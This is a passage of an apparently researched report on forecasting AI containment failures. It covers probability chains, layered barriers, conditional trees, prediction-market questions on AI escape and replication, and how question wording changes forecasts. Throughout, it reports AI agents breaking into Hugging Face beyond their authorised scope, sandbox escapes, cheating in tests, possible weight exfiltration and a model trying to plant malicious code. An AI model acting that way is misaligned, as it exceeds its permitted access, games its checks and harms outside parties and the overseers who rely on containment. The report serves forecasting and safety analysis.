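There is hardly any data for the last step because nobody can count the incidents that never became known. Discovery can also be slow, as with Anthropic's January incident, so P(known) should be smaller when the window is short.

### Why a simulated rate doesn't carry over

AISI's 29.2% must be adjusted before it is used to forecast real incidents, because testers choose scenarios in which the behaviour they want to study could occur, and most real runs offer no such opportunity. If one real run in 1,000 offered it, and Astra behaved in those runs as it did in the simulation, the rate across all runs would be about 0.03%. The forecast is directly proportional to the fraction of real runs that offer the opportunity, which nobody has published.

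Small details of the instructions matter too. In AISI's hacking challenge in July, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But as OpenAI points out, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause of their unsanctioned actions. Sol took such action in about 3% of its runs there, half its rate in the September simulation and less than a quarter of its cheating rate. Sol's rate varies with the set-up and with what the testers count.

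Switching off safeguards should make the measured rate higher than the rate for ordinary customers, whose requests pass through the classifiers. A forecast about a developer's own hacking tests needs less adjustment for this, because developers switch safeguards off in those tests too, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks no real person can be harmed. These effects push the measured rate in opposite directions, so a forecaster who doesn't know which is stronger should widen the estimated range instead of moving it up or down.

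Comparisons between models, like absolute rates, may not carry over from one setting to another. In the September simulation, Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's. But OpenAI reports from its own evaluations that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that it is significantly less likely to circumvent controls in realistic browsing and office settings. Both results could be correct if Astra is more careful in everyday work and more aggressive in hacking tasks. In that case, a forecaster should use AISI's ranking for hacking tests and OpenAI's for office work. The essay on Astra's system card disputes that the better behaviour is good news and argues that some of it may be a warning sign.

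### Do long chains push the answer too low?

Some critics reject the whole method. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues against it with the example of an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

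According to Arbital, people forget how much they would have learned by the time the later stages arrive. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so 50% is too low for the fifth. People also tend to choose middling probabilities and overlook other routes to the same outcome. A sceptic can exploit this by adding stages. Five stages at 50% each give about 3%, and splitting each into two stages at 50% gives about 0.1%, although the event is the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, concludes that people should abandon the method.

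Forecasters can make the same mistake with layered barriers. Suppose an agent must get past three barriers, each of which fails in 10% of environments. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of environments. But suppose one environment in ten is badly maintained, and each barrier fails 82% of the time there and 2% of the time elsewhere. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together 5.5% of the time, or 55 times as often.

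The chain gives the right answer here if the forecaster uses conditional probabilities. Once the first barrier has failed, the environment is probably a bad one, so the second has a 68% chance of failing, and if it fails too, the third has an 82% chance. Multiplying these by the first barrier's 10% gives 5.5%. The main reply to the critics is that the formula is a theorem of probability, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Silver's forecast is also a single case, famous because it failed, and Arbital grants that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable.

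Estimating each step is still difficult in practice, because people find it hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row. It helps to estimate each step as though the earlier ones had just been reported in the news. A forecaster can also compare the result with a count of actual incidents, where one exists. The middle column above gives 2.4 known escapes per 100,000 runs, close to the 2.1 incidents per 100,000 in Anthropic's tests. But this match doesn't show that the five invented percentages are right, since many other combinations have the same product.

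Adding up alternative routes accounts for paths that a single chain of steps leaves out, but it can overestimate the chance of escape, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues. If a forecaster lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If the true chance for each is 1%, it is 18%. The routes are also usually not independent, because a model too weak for one is often too weak for the others.

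### Choosing early indicators with conditional trees

Conditional probabilities can also show which early events would give the best warning of a later one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, in interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each participant estimated the risk, then named intermediate events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended indicators that correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another.

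The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered a few each. They estimated how likely each indicator was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how far the answer to each question would be expected to move a person's forecast. Let U be the final outcome and c the indicator. The value of information is

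VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. Dividing VOI by its maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove. An event that would change the forecast greatly but almost never happens scores low, as does a likely event that would change nothing.

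One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would lock many people out of their money, the internet or the vote by 2030. If it happened, this person's extinction estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Learning whether it happens would therefore remove about 25% of the person's uncertainty about extinction, even though the person thinks it almost certainly won't. The group's average reduction was only 3.55%, and this one answer accounted for most of it.

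Three questions on the shorter list concerned some loss of control, but none was specifically about a containment failure. In the table, "multiplier" is the average factor by which the group's extinction estimates would rise if the event occurred.

| Indicator | Group | Chance | Multiplier | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
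| | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| A leading developer's system is found to have acted deceptively by 2030 | Superforecasters | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
| | Experts | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Superforecasters | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |

By comparison, ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms each removed at most 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But there were so few participants that none of the differences between individual indicators on the shorter list was statistically significant.

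The study's forecasters often began with answers that made extinction together with the indicator more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. Their conditional estimates were too high relative to their overall ones, the reverse of the error that Arbital describes. Breaking a forecast into parts also doesn't always lower it. When seven superforecasters later worked through all 16 combinations of four indicators, their average extinction estimate was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their estimates, perhaps because of events in between or because of the exercise itself.

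A published breakdown also helps people see where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters take someone else's structure and enter their own probabilities. Two people who both put an escape at 5% may find that one expects frequent attempts against strong barriers while the other expects rare attempts against weak ones, so they would respond differently to news of a sandbox flaw.

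The power-seeking indicator is the closest to an escape. It requires that a system costing at least $5 million hack, spread itself, acquire computing power or do something similar on its own, and that developers then try to disable or destroy it. The version that the institute posted on Manifold, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, also requires credible sources to report it, which is the last step of the chain. OpenAI's agents probably met the hacking condition in July 2026, and the company then quarantined the main model's weights. If quarantine counts as an attempt to disable the system, the indicator has already occurred. McCaslin and colleagues proposed surveying their participants again as indicators resolve from 2030 onwards, to see whether people change their forecasts as much as they predicted. This case might allow them to start early.

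## What have forecasting platforms and prediction markets said, and how reliable are they?

Before July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold thought an AI system was likely to break into someone else's computers by the early 2030s, but unlikely to do so by mid-2026. Their forecasts come from about fifteen questions on containment failures and related events, most of which had fewer than 50 participants.

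### The forecasts

Metaculus has asked about third-party intrusion in two ways. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* is a yes-or-no question, which the site has run with deadlines at the end of 2024 and the end of 2032. Manifold copied the 2032 version. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks for a date. Each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines the answers. The combined forecast gives the event a 25% chance of happening before the lower quartile, 50% before the median and 75% before the upper quartile.

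Two other Manifold markets cover a broader and a narrower version of the same event. *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* counts attempts at significant harm as well as successes. *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* counts only break-ins to closely guarded targets, such as the controls of a power grid.

Manifold has a market on autonomous replication, *AI Warning Signs*. Metaculus has a matching question, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, but nobody had entered a forecast on it by January 2025. Another Metaculus question, *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), is only about ability, so it could resolve without any system ever replicating.

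Two questions are about the theft of model weights. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* is about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face took any of OpenAI's weights. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...* is about theft in a cyberattack on Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The remaining questions concern harm or loss of control, which could follow from a containment failure or from something else. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires over $100 million in damage, and Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) is about significant real-world harm from an early kind of AI agent. Manifold also has a market on the Forecasting Research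 Institute's question about shutting down a power-seeking system.

| Platform | Event | Window | Forecast | People | Status at last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Reported unauthorised access | before 2025 | 5% (December 2024) | 29 | resolved no |
| Metaculus | Reported unauthorised access | before 2033 | 91%, then 95% (autumn 2024); 95% (November 2025) | – | open |
| Manifold | Reported unauthorised access | before 2033 | 88% (April 2025) | 40 | open |
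| Metaculus | Access outside the designated environment | date | median July 2028 (July 2025); November 2028 (November 2025) | 14; 16 | open |
| Manifold | Access to restricted high-risk systems | by end of 2045 | 61% (December 2025) | 3 | open |
| Manifold | Public "rogue AI" incident | by 2029 | 89% (July 2025) | 44 | open |
| Manifold | Replication onto 50 devices | before 2030 | 82% (January and April 2025) | 17; 18 | open |
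| Metaculus | Replication onto 50 devices | before 2030 | none (January 2025) | 0 | open |
| Metaculus | First model able to replicate | date | median November 2026 (February 2025) | 2 | open |
| Metaculus | Confirmed loss of OpenAI weights in July incident | before 2027 | 7% (September 2026) | 14 | open |
| Manifold | Lab announces theft of weights | before 2027 | 41% (May 2026) | 36 | open |
| Manifold | Loss of control costing over $100 million | in 2026 | 22% (April 2026); 25% (May 2026) | 23; 26 | open |
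| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion damage | before 2032 | 75% (January 2025) | 135 | open |
| Manifold | AI shut down for power-seeking | before 2050 | 66% (May 2025) | 8 | open |
| Metaculus | Significant harm from an AI agent | date | median May 2024 (June 2023) | 43 | closed, awaiting resolution (November 2025) |

All of these values except the 7% predate the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show how far the attack changed forecasters' minds.

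The 7% is the chance both that the agents took a copy of the weights in July and that somebody confirms it before 2027, so the chance that they took a copy is higher. Confirmation is far from certain, because OpenAI's outside investigators had agreed not to examine the extent of the security compromise. A forecaster who agrees with the 7% and thinks a theft would have a 50% chance of being confirmed by then must think there is a 14% chance that the agents took the weights.

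### Real-money contracts

Polymarket and Kalshi do not appear to have listed a contract on an AI escape, although they list many on other AI events. The Information reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Traders on the two exchanges gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing the following year that it had developed AGI, a system as smart as a person.

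A few contracts are more closely related to safety. One on Kalshi is on whether an AI company will pause for safety reasons before 2027. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* reports a Polymarket contract on that question, priced at 44 cents in early July 2026. Trading volume in the previous 24 hours was only about $5,500, so real-money markets can be thinly traded too.

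Most of the money on prediction markets goes into subjects other than AI containment failures. Sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Exchanges also have reason to be wary of contracts on disasters. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes how Polymarket removed a market on nuclear war within hours, after close to a million dollars of trading. A contract on AI escapes might draw similar complaints. It might also be hard to settle, since Kalshi and Polymarket have resolved the same event differently before. The law firm Steptoe describes that case in *It's Not on the House*.

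### Do the forecasts agree with one another?

Four of the forecasts concern roughly the same event, a third-party intrusion, but over very different periods. If the rate is constant, a probability P over t years implies an annual rate of −ln(1 − P)/t, which puts all four on the same scale.

| Forecast | Time covered | Implied rate per year | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% before 2025 | 22 days | 0.85 | 57% |
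| 95% before 2033, from October 2024 | 8.2 years | 0.37 | 31% |
| 88% before 2033, from April 2025 | 7.7 years | 0.28 | 24% |
| Median of November 2028, from November 2025 | 3 years | 0.23 | 21% |

The forecast with the shortest window implies the highest rate, but it should imply the lowest. AI systems have become better at hacking, so the last three weeks of 2024 should have been less dangerous than an average three weeks between then and 2033. Anyone who believed the 95% forecast should have given those three weeks a probability of about 2% or less.

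Forecasters who said 5% may have meant little more than "very unlikely", and they had hardly any reason to be more precise. On Metaculus' baseline score, a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty gets 100. The community's forecast of 5% scored 93.0 when the question resolved as no, and a forecast of 2% would have scored about 97.

### How the July incident compares with the forecasts

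OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Judging by its title, the date question covers this break-in, though its detailed criteria might exclude it. If the break-in counts, it came almost nine months before the lower quartile of the November 2025 forecast (8 April 2027) and more than two years before the median.

On 24 November 2025, the forecast's lower quartile was 500 days away, and the break-in began after 229 days. Assuming a constant rate, a 25% chance over 500 days implies roughly a 12% chance of an intrusion that early (1 − 0.75^(229/500)). The forecast looks worse if Anthropic's incident of January 2026 also counts, because the same calculation gives only a 2% to 4% chance of an intrusion by then.

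One miss of this size is modest evidence against the forecasters, because events with a true probability of 12% still happen about one time in eight. Suppose a rival had put the chance of a break-in by July at 50%. She would have given the incident about four times the probability the platform did, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour her by about four to one. But that ratio assumes the reader chose the question before knowing the outcome. People look up this forecast because of the Hugging Face attack and rarely look up forecasts of events that didn't arrive early, so the ratio overstates the evidence against the platform.

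On at least one older question, forecasters may have erred in the other direction, by expecting harm too soon. In June 2023, they put a 75% chance on a report of significant harm from a system like Auto-GPT by mid-January 2025. The question was still awaiting resolution in November 2025, which could mean either that no qualifying report had appeared or that one had and Metaculus hadn't acted on it.

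There are too few questions here to show that forecasters consistently expect containment failures too late. If half of all events came before the forecasts' lower quartile, instead of the expected quarter, it would take about a dozen independent questions for the excess to reach two standard errors. The incidents of 2026 can't provide a dozen independent questions by themselves, because one event can settle several questions.

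The same break-in makes the yes-or-no forecasts look excellent. If it counts for the "before 2033" question, the 95% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 (lower is better) and Manifold's 88% gets 0.014. The 12% implied for July would have scored 0.77. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the timing and still score very well on a question with eight years to run. Such a score is little help to anyone who needs a forecast for the next six months, such as an insurer or a developer planning a test.

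### Small crowds and small stakes

The date question had only 16 forecasters in November 2025, while a Metaculus question about the top score on an index of AI benchmarks in August 2026 drew 109. One or two people can move a small group's combined forecast, although small groups aren't necessarily bad at forecasting.

Between July and November 2025, two people joined the date question and its median moved from 10 July 2028 to 20 November 2028. Part of the change could be a sensible response to time passing without an intrusion. If intrusions occur at a constant rate, each day without one moves the whole forecast a day later, and the median moved by 133 days over a period of 143. But the lower quartile moved by only 68 days, so the passage of time doesn't explain the whole change. In November, a list beside the Metaculus question on Auto-GPT also gave a different median for the date question,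 6 June 2029, more than six months later than the one on the question's own page.

Very small bets can move prices on Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana. In May 2026, a trading bot bet 78 mana, worth about 78 cents at the exchange rate Manifold used in 2023, that no major lab would announce a theft of model weights before 2027. The bet lowered the market's probability of an announcement from 43.3% to 39.6%. The bot's estimate was 18%, and another bot that had bet the same way had an estimate of 25%, but neither bet enough to bring the price down to its estimate.

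The record at the time supports the bots. One of them noted that no major lab had documented a theft of its weights in the market's two and a half years. With no documented thefts in that period, the Jeffreys formula gives a probability of about 10% for the rest of 2026, a quarter of the market price. Human traders may have had reasons to expect a higher risk, such as the growing skill of AI hackers, but the price doesn't show whether they did.

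The steady 82% on replication is no more informative, because hardly anyone traded. The price was 82% on 31 January 2025 and again in April, and in between, one trader joined and total trading rose by five mana. In a busy market, an unchanged price would mean that traders had absorbed the news and still agreed with the price.

Some prices reflect no forecast, because Manifold markets open at 50% before anybody has bet. In *AI Doom Markets*, a user who had just created a Manifold market calls its probabilities meaningless because the market was empty. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* had a price of 50% with three traders, who may have disagreed evenly or bet too little to move the opening price.

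### Long waits

Prices can be misleading when a market takes years to pay out, even if many people trade in it. Suppose a real-money contract pays out if an AI system replicates autonomously within four years, the true chance is 3%, and the money staked earns no interest. A trader who knows this can bet on "no", which has a 97% chance of paying a dollar. But she has to wait four years for the money, and at 4% interest an expected 97 cents in four years is worth only 83 cents today. She gains from the bet only if "no" costs less than 83 cents, so the price of "yes" could stay as high as 17 cents without giving her a reason to correct it.

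People who bet on "yes" get their money as soon as the event happens and the exchange settles the market, but those who bet on "no" usually have to wait for the deadline. This discourages "no" bets, which tends to keep the prices of unlikely events too high. Play money earns no interest, but traders may still prefer markets that settle next month to ones that settle in 2030.

### People who know before the public does

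Developers often know about a containment failure before anyone else, so some of their employees could bet on a question whose answer they already know. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the alarm that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face incident came on 19 July, two days before the company announced its part in it. Hugging Face had already described the intrusion publicly, but its post did not identify OpenAI as the source (The Philadelphia Inquirer). Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three incidents. When OpenAI revealed other sandbox escapes by the same model, it did not say when they had occurred (Fortune, 2026).

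In 2023, people with inside knowledge traded on AI news on Manifold. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 20 May, a user who knew about it created a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price from 50% to 10%. Several people who had heard about the statement then bought "yes". The centre asked the user to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of removing markets to protect secrets. The statement came out on 30 May.

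The insiders made the price more accurate, as defenders of insider trading would expect. But several agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply. They also encouraged many joke comments, which persuaded some people that there was no statement. The site's top trader was 95% sure that insiders were active but put the chance for May at only 55%, because he could not tell whether they knew the date. Someone relying on the price at that stage would have put the chance of the event at about 50%, although a handful of people knew it was coming.

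Larger sums may give insiders a stronger motive. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less, across all 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% in military and defence markets. In the last twelve hours before those military and defence markets closed, winning bets of this kind outnumbered losing ones.

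The researchers caution that such success doesn't prove insider trading, because the public can misjudge an event, as it did with Donald Trump's victory in 2024. A single surprising strike would also raise the percentage if many of the bets were on it. Still, the pattern fits their account of who has an advantage. They think the risk of insider trading is greatest when a small group makes a decision for an institution, because enough people know about it for someone to be tempted. An AI company deciding when to disclose an incident is in much the same position as a government planning a strike.

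Inside knowledge is more valuable when a market covers a shorter period. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the average price of "yes" was 10 cents if the attack had to come on a particular day and 43 cents if the window was longer than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would have made a profit of about $9,000 in the first case and $1,325 in the second. An employee who knows of an unannounced escape would gain little by buying "yes" at 95 cents in a market on an escape "before 2033", but could gain a lot from a contract that expires this month.

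Exchanges can forbid insider trading. Kalshi's rules for its contract on a safety pause bar anyone who holds material non-public information from trading. This protects other traders, but if people obey the rule, the price won't reflect what the best-informed people know. Forecasters would then see fewer of the sudden price jumps that might signal hidden incidents.

Even if insiders had been free to trade, nobody could have learned of the start of the July attack from a prediction market, because for about a week nobody had the information a trader would have needed. OpenAI's alarm came days after the attack had ended, and Hugging Face thought the attacker was human.

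### Traders who could cause the event

Some contracts pay people who can cause the event they bet on. In July 2026, regulators approved Kalshi's plan for contracts on flight cancellations. According to Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026), social media users warned that somebody might try to shut down an airport to win a bet, and Kalshi paused the plan. It later listed a narrower contract on whether more than half of the flights into New York's Kennedy airport would be cancelled on 22 and 23 October.

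Traders may find it easier to bring about AI events than airport closures. The AI Times' *Polymarket Bets Surge on AI Agent Lawsuit by End of February* (2026) describes a market on whether an AI agent from Moltbook, a social network for such agents, would sue a human by 28 February. The price was about 40%, although most legal experts considered the event highly implausible. If the vague criteria allowed it, a trader could have bought "yes" and then told an agent to file legal papers.

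How much this threatens forecasts of containment failure depends on the event. A trader could run an agent with poor safeguards and hope that it breaks into something, but a loss of control costing $100 million would be much harder to cause. The *AI Warning Signs* market counts the intentional release of a self-replicating system, provided it then spreads without human control. But trading on that market was worth only about $24 at the 2023 exchange rate, so it gave nobody a financial reason to commit a serious crime, whereas a contract with $10 million at stake would.

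Employees could also influence whether the public finds out about an escape. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counts people who can shape an outcome through their jobs as potential insiders. An AI company employee who had bet on "no" would profit if the company delayed the announcement until after the market's deadline. Delaying an announcement takes less effort than causing an escape and is harder to detect.

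### The platforms' general record

The main reply to these doubts is that forecasting platforms do well when many of their forecasts are checked together. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. It also claims to have beaten all other prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections and to have matched FiveThirtyEight, an election forecaster. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that play money and amateur traders don't by themselves make forecasts unreliable.

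The Polymarket data come from outside the exchange and support the same conclusion. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the 14% success rate of long shots was broadly in line with their prices. It also cites research on Kalshi in which traders slightly overestimated low-probability outcomes. Long waits would push prices in the same direction. The 5% forecast for the last three weeks of 2024, which came from a site without trading, looks like the same error.

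Accuracy averaged over many questions is a weaker guide to the accuracy of forecasts near 0% or 100%. An error of four percentage points hardly matters when the forecast is 50%. But if the forecast is 95%, the true chance of "yes" could be anywhere from 91% to 99%, so the chance of "no" could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, a ninefold range.

The method of combining forecasts can also matter when probabilities are near zero. On *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, a Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred about theft by an AI cyberattack before 2025, the mean forecast was 10.1%, about twice the median of 5.0% that Metaculus displayed. The two also differed on the question about AI malfunctions before 2032, where the median was 75% and the mean was 64.1%, because some of the 135 forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the rest.

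A good overall record can also come from easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that always being right about whether the sun will rise shows no skill, so it is fairer to compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which averages zero across forecasters. On the "before 2025" question, the community's combined forecast scored 1.2, slightly above that average. Combining 29 opinions helped a little, but the score doesn't show that 5% was close to the true chance.

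Election markets can draw on polls and long histories, so they are also a poor stand-in for questions about events that have never happened, such as autonomous replication, where traders may wait years to learn whether they were right. A platform's general calibration therefore supports a forecast on AI escape only to the extent that its traders can transfer skills from other subjects. Some traders probably can, since adjusting for a short window or a demanding definition works the same way in every subject.

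Nobody can yet test this directly. Of the fifteen forecasts in the table above, only the one for "before 2025" had resolved by the last date shown. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that n questions cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated for probabilities much below 5/n, because too few of the events would happen. By that rule, it takes about 70 questions to test forecasts of 7% and 500 to test forecasts of 1%.

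## How does the wording of a question change the forecast?

A forecasting question usually has a short title and longer resolution criteria, and the two can describe different events. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power as Iran's Supreme Leader. The criteria included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might cover being stuck in a lift for half an hour. In a question about AI escapes, a single clause can decide whether the Hugging Face attack counts, so a forecaster who reads only the title may be estimating the probability of the wrong event.

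### Which systems count, and how independent must they be?

The question on unauthorised access before 2033, which runs on both Metaculus and Manifold, covers any AI system. Manifold's criteria for the question on replication before 2030 cover only systems that run on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots), so a worm with a small neural network that could only guess passwords would not count.

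Manifold's question on restricted high-risk systems draws on the MIT AI Risk Initiative and runs to the end of 2045. It requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during training or tests, so the word "deployed" could exclude most of them.

Some questions set a minimum size. The Manifold market on Russian theft of model weights covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...* raises its threshold over time, from "10e26" for 2026 to "10e32" for 2036. In standard computer notation, 10e26 means 10²⁷, though whoever wrote the question may have meant 10²⁶.

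The forecast also depends on how many systems the question covers. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes a question about whether the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list mentions asking about any of the first ten such models as an alternative. If each model independently had a 2% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 18%.

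The same entry offers two ways to handle other factors that might affect the answer, such as regulation and the amount of safety work. Forecasters can assume a middling scenario, or they can average over all scenarios, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of sending out copies in nine out of ten equally likely scenarios and a 40% chance in the tenth, where developers are careless. The middling scenario gives 1%, but the average is 4.9%. *AI safety forecasting questions* describes the average as better defined and easier for readers to understand, though harder for forecasters to think about. Forecasters who assume a middling scenario each have a different one in mind.

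In the background text of *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, "independently" means "without human guidance". The text doesn't specify how much guidance is too much, which matters because people gave the agents in the 2026 record their tasks. Under the more exact replication criteria, a person may release the system on purpose, a victim may click on a link, and the system may send data back to whoever released it. But a system that needs a signal from its operator to keep spreading doesn't count. The 2045 question excludes cases in which people explicitly told the system to break in, but allows broad instructions such as "improve our security".

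Suppose a criminal gang releases a worm that uses a language model to break into computers, and then leaves it alone. If the worm copies itself onto thousands of machines, the replication question resolves yes. The same event wouldn't count toward a yes on the 2045 question, because the gang meant the worm to break in. The 2033 question is arguable, since the gang chose the goal but didn't guide any of the break-ins.

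Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* would count the gang's worm too, because the "user" in the title is the owner of the newly infected machine. The question also covers an AI system that escapes on its own, but only if it spreads to gain computing resources or to avoid being turned off. An agent that copied itself to finish a test task would meet neither condition. The outcome would therefore depend on the agent's motive, which experts disagreed about most after the Hugging Face attack.

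### What has to happen, and on what scale?

The Manifold market on a "rogue AI" incident counts attempts to cause significant harm, and its creator promises to interpret "attempts" liberally. A language model that began advising people not to install security updates would qualify. Mythos 5's failed attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests would probably qualify too. The questions on unauthorised access count only access that the system gained.

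To count as replication, at least one copy must be live and must copy itself again, so one machine that sent out 50 dormant copies would not satisfy the criteria. The criteria are less clear about agents. The software that lets a model act is small, and it could spread to 50 devices while every copy used a single set of weights on the developer's servers. Some readers would call that an AI system replicating itself, while others would insist that the weights be copied, as in the criteria's own example of copying.

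The threshold of 50 devices also requires that at least ten belong to a different person or company. In the criteria's example, 50 infected devices are not enough because one company owns 41 of them. Even if OpenAI's agents had put live copies of themselves on all 41 of the Hugging Face server workers they reached, they would have needed ten more devices outside Hugging Face.

How much a minimum number of devices in the question lowers the forecast depends on how the system spreads. Suppose a system starts on one device, and each doubling of the number of devices has an 80% chance of succeeding. It reaches 10 devices 48% of the time, 50 devices 28% of the time and 1,000 devices 11% of the time. If each doubling has a 99% chance instead, it reaches 50 devices 94% of the time and 1,000 devices 90% of the time. The exact number in the criteria therefore matters much more for a system that often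 fails to copy itself than for one that spreads like the Slammer worm.

Other questions set the threshold in money. The Manifold market on loss of control requires that an AI system directly cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026, and it excludes cases where people misused the system or the system worked as designed. Software can do far more damage than that without any autonomy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost businesses billions of dollars. An AI agent that deleted the wrong database could meet the $100 million threshold while remaining easy to shut off, though one commenter on the market finds it hard to imagine a qualifying incident without a system autonomous enough to settle permanently on unsecured servers.

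Words like "directly" can make a question's criteria as strict as a numerical threshold does. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* requires that an incident be "directly attributed" to a problem with an AI system or to its misuse. A commenter who objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously" predicted that nothing would ever meet it. Serious accidents tend to have several causes, and the 2026 incidents are typical, since a misconfigured test and the model's choices both contributed.

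### What evidence counts, and when must it appear?

The replication question accepts "credible sources" without naming any. The 2045 question requires an official report from a government, regulator, security agency or international organisation, or major news coverage of those bodies' findings. At least one such body, or news coverage citing one, must also describe the event as a serious or major breach. The question on replication against user intent resolves on evidence its creator finds compelling.

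Questions about lost model weights show how much wording can matter. Suppose Russian spies bribe an OpenAI employee to copy the company's weights in 2027, and US intelligence agencies announce the theft in 2028.

- Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030, so it would resolve yes.
- The market on Russian theft would also resolve yes, because it accepts attribution by US intelligence and counts insiders who act for Russia.
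- Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* would resolve no. Its deadline is the start of 2027, and it requires the company itself to disclose a cyberattack.
- Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* would also resolve no, because it covers only what OpenAI's agents took during the Hugging Face incident.

If a model copied its own weights, the word "exfiltrated" in the question about training size would cover it, but "stolen or leaked" might not, since no person stole or leaked them. A forecaster who used the probability from one of these questions for another would be confusing theft with self-exfiltration.

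A requirement that the company disclose the theft is hard to meet. A trading bot on Manifold split it into three conditions: an attacker must succeed, the stolen material must include weights and not just code or data, and the company must announce the theft. Another bot's comment mentions a near miss from April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview but, according to Anthropic, did not take the weights.

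Strict rules about evidence can also make a question impossible to settle. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and hired an expert to check 100 of them. Three could not be settled. In two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. A question on AI escapes that could be settled only by a particular agency's report could fail the same way if the agency never wrote one.

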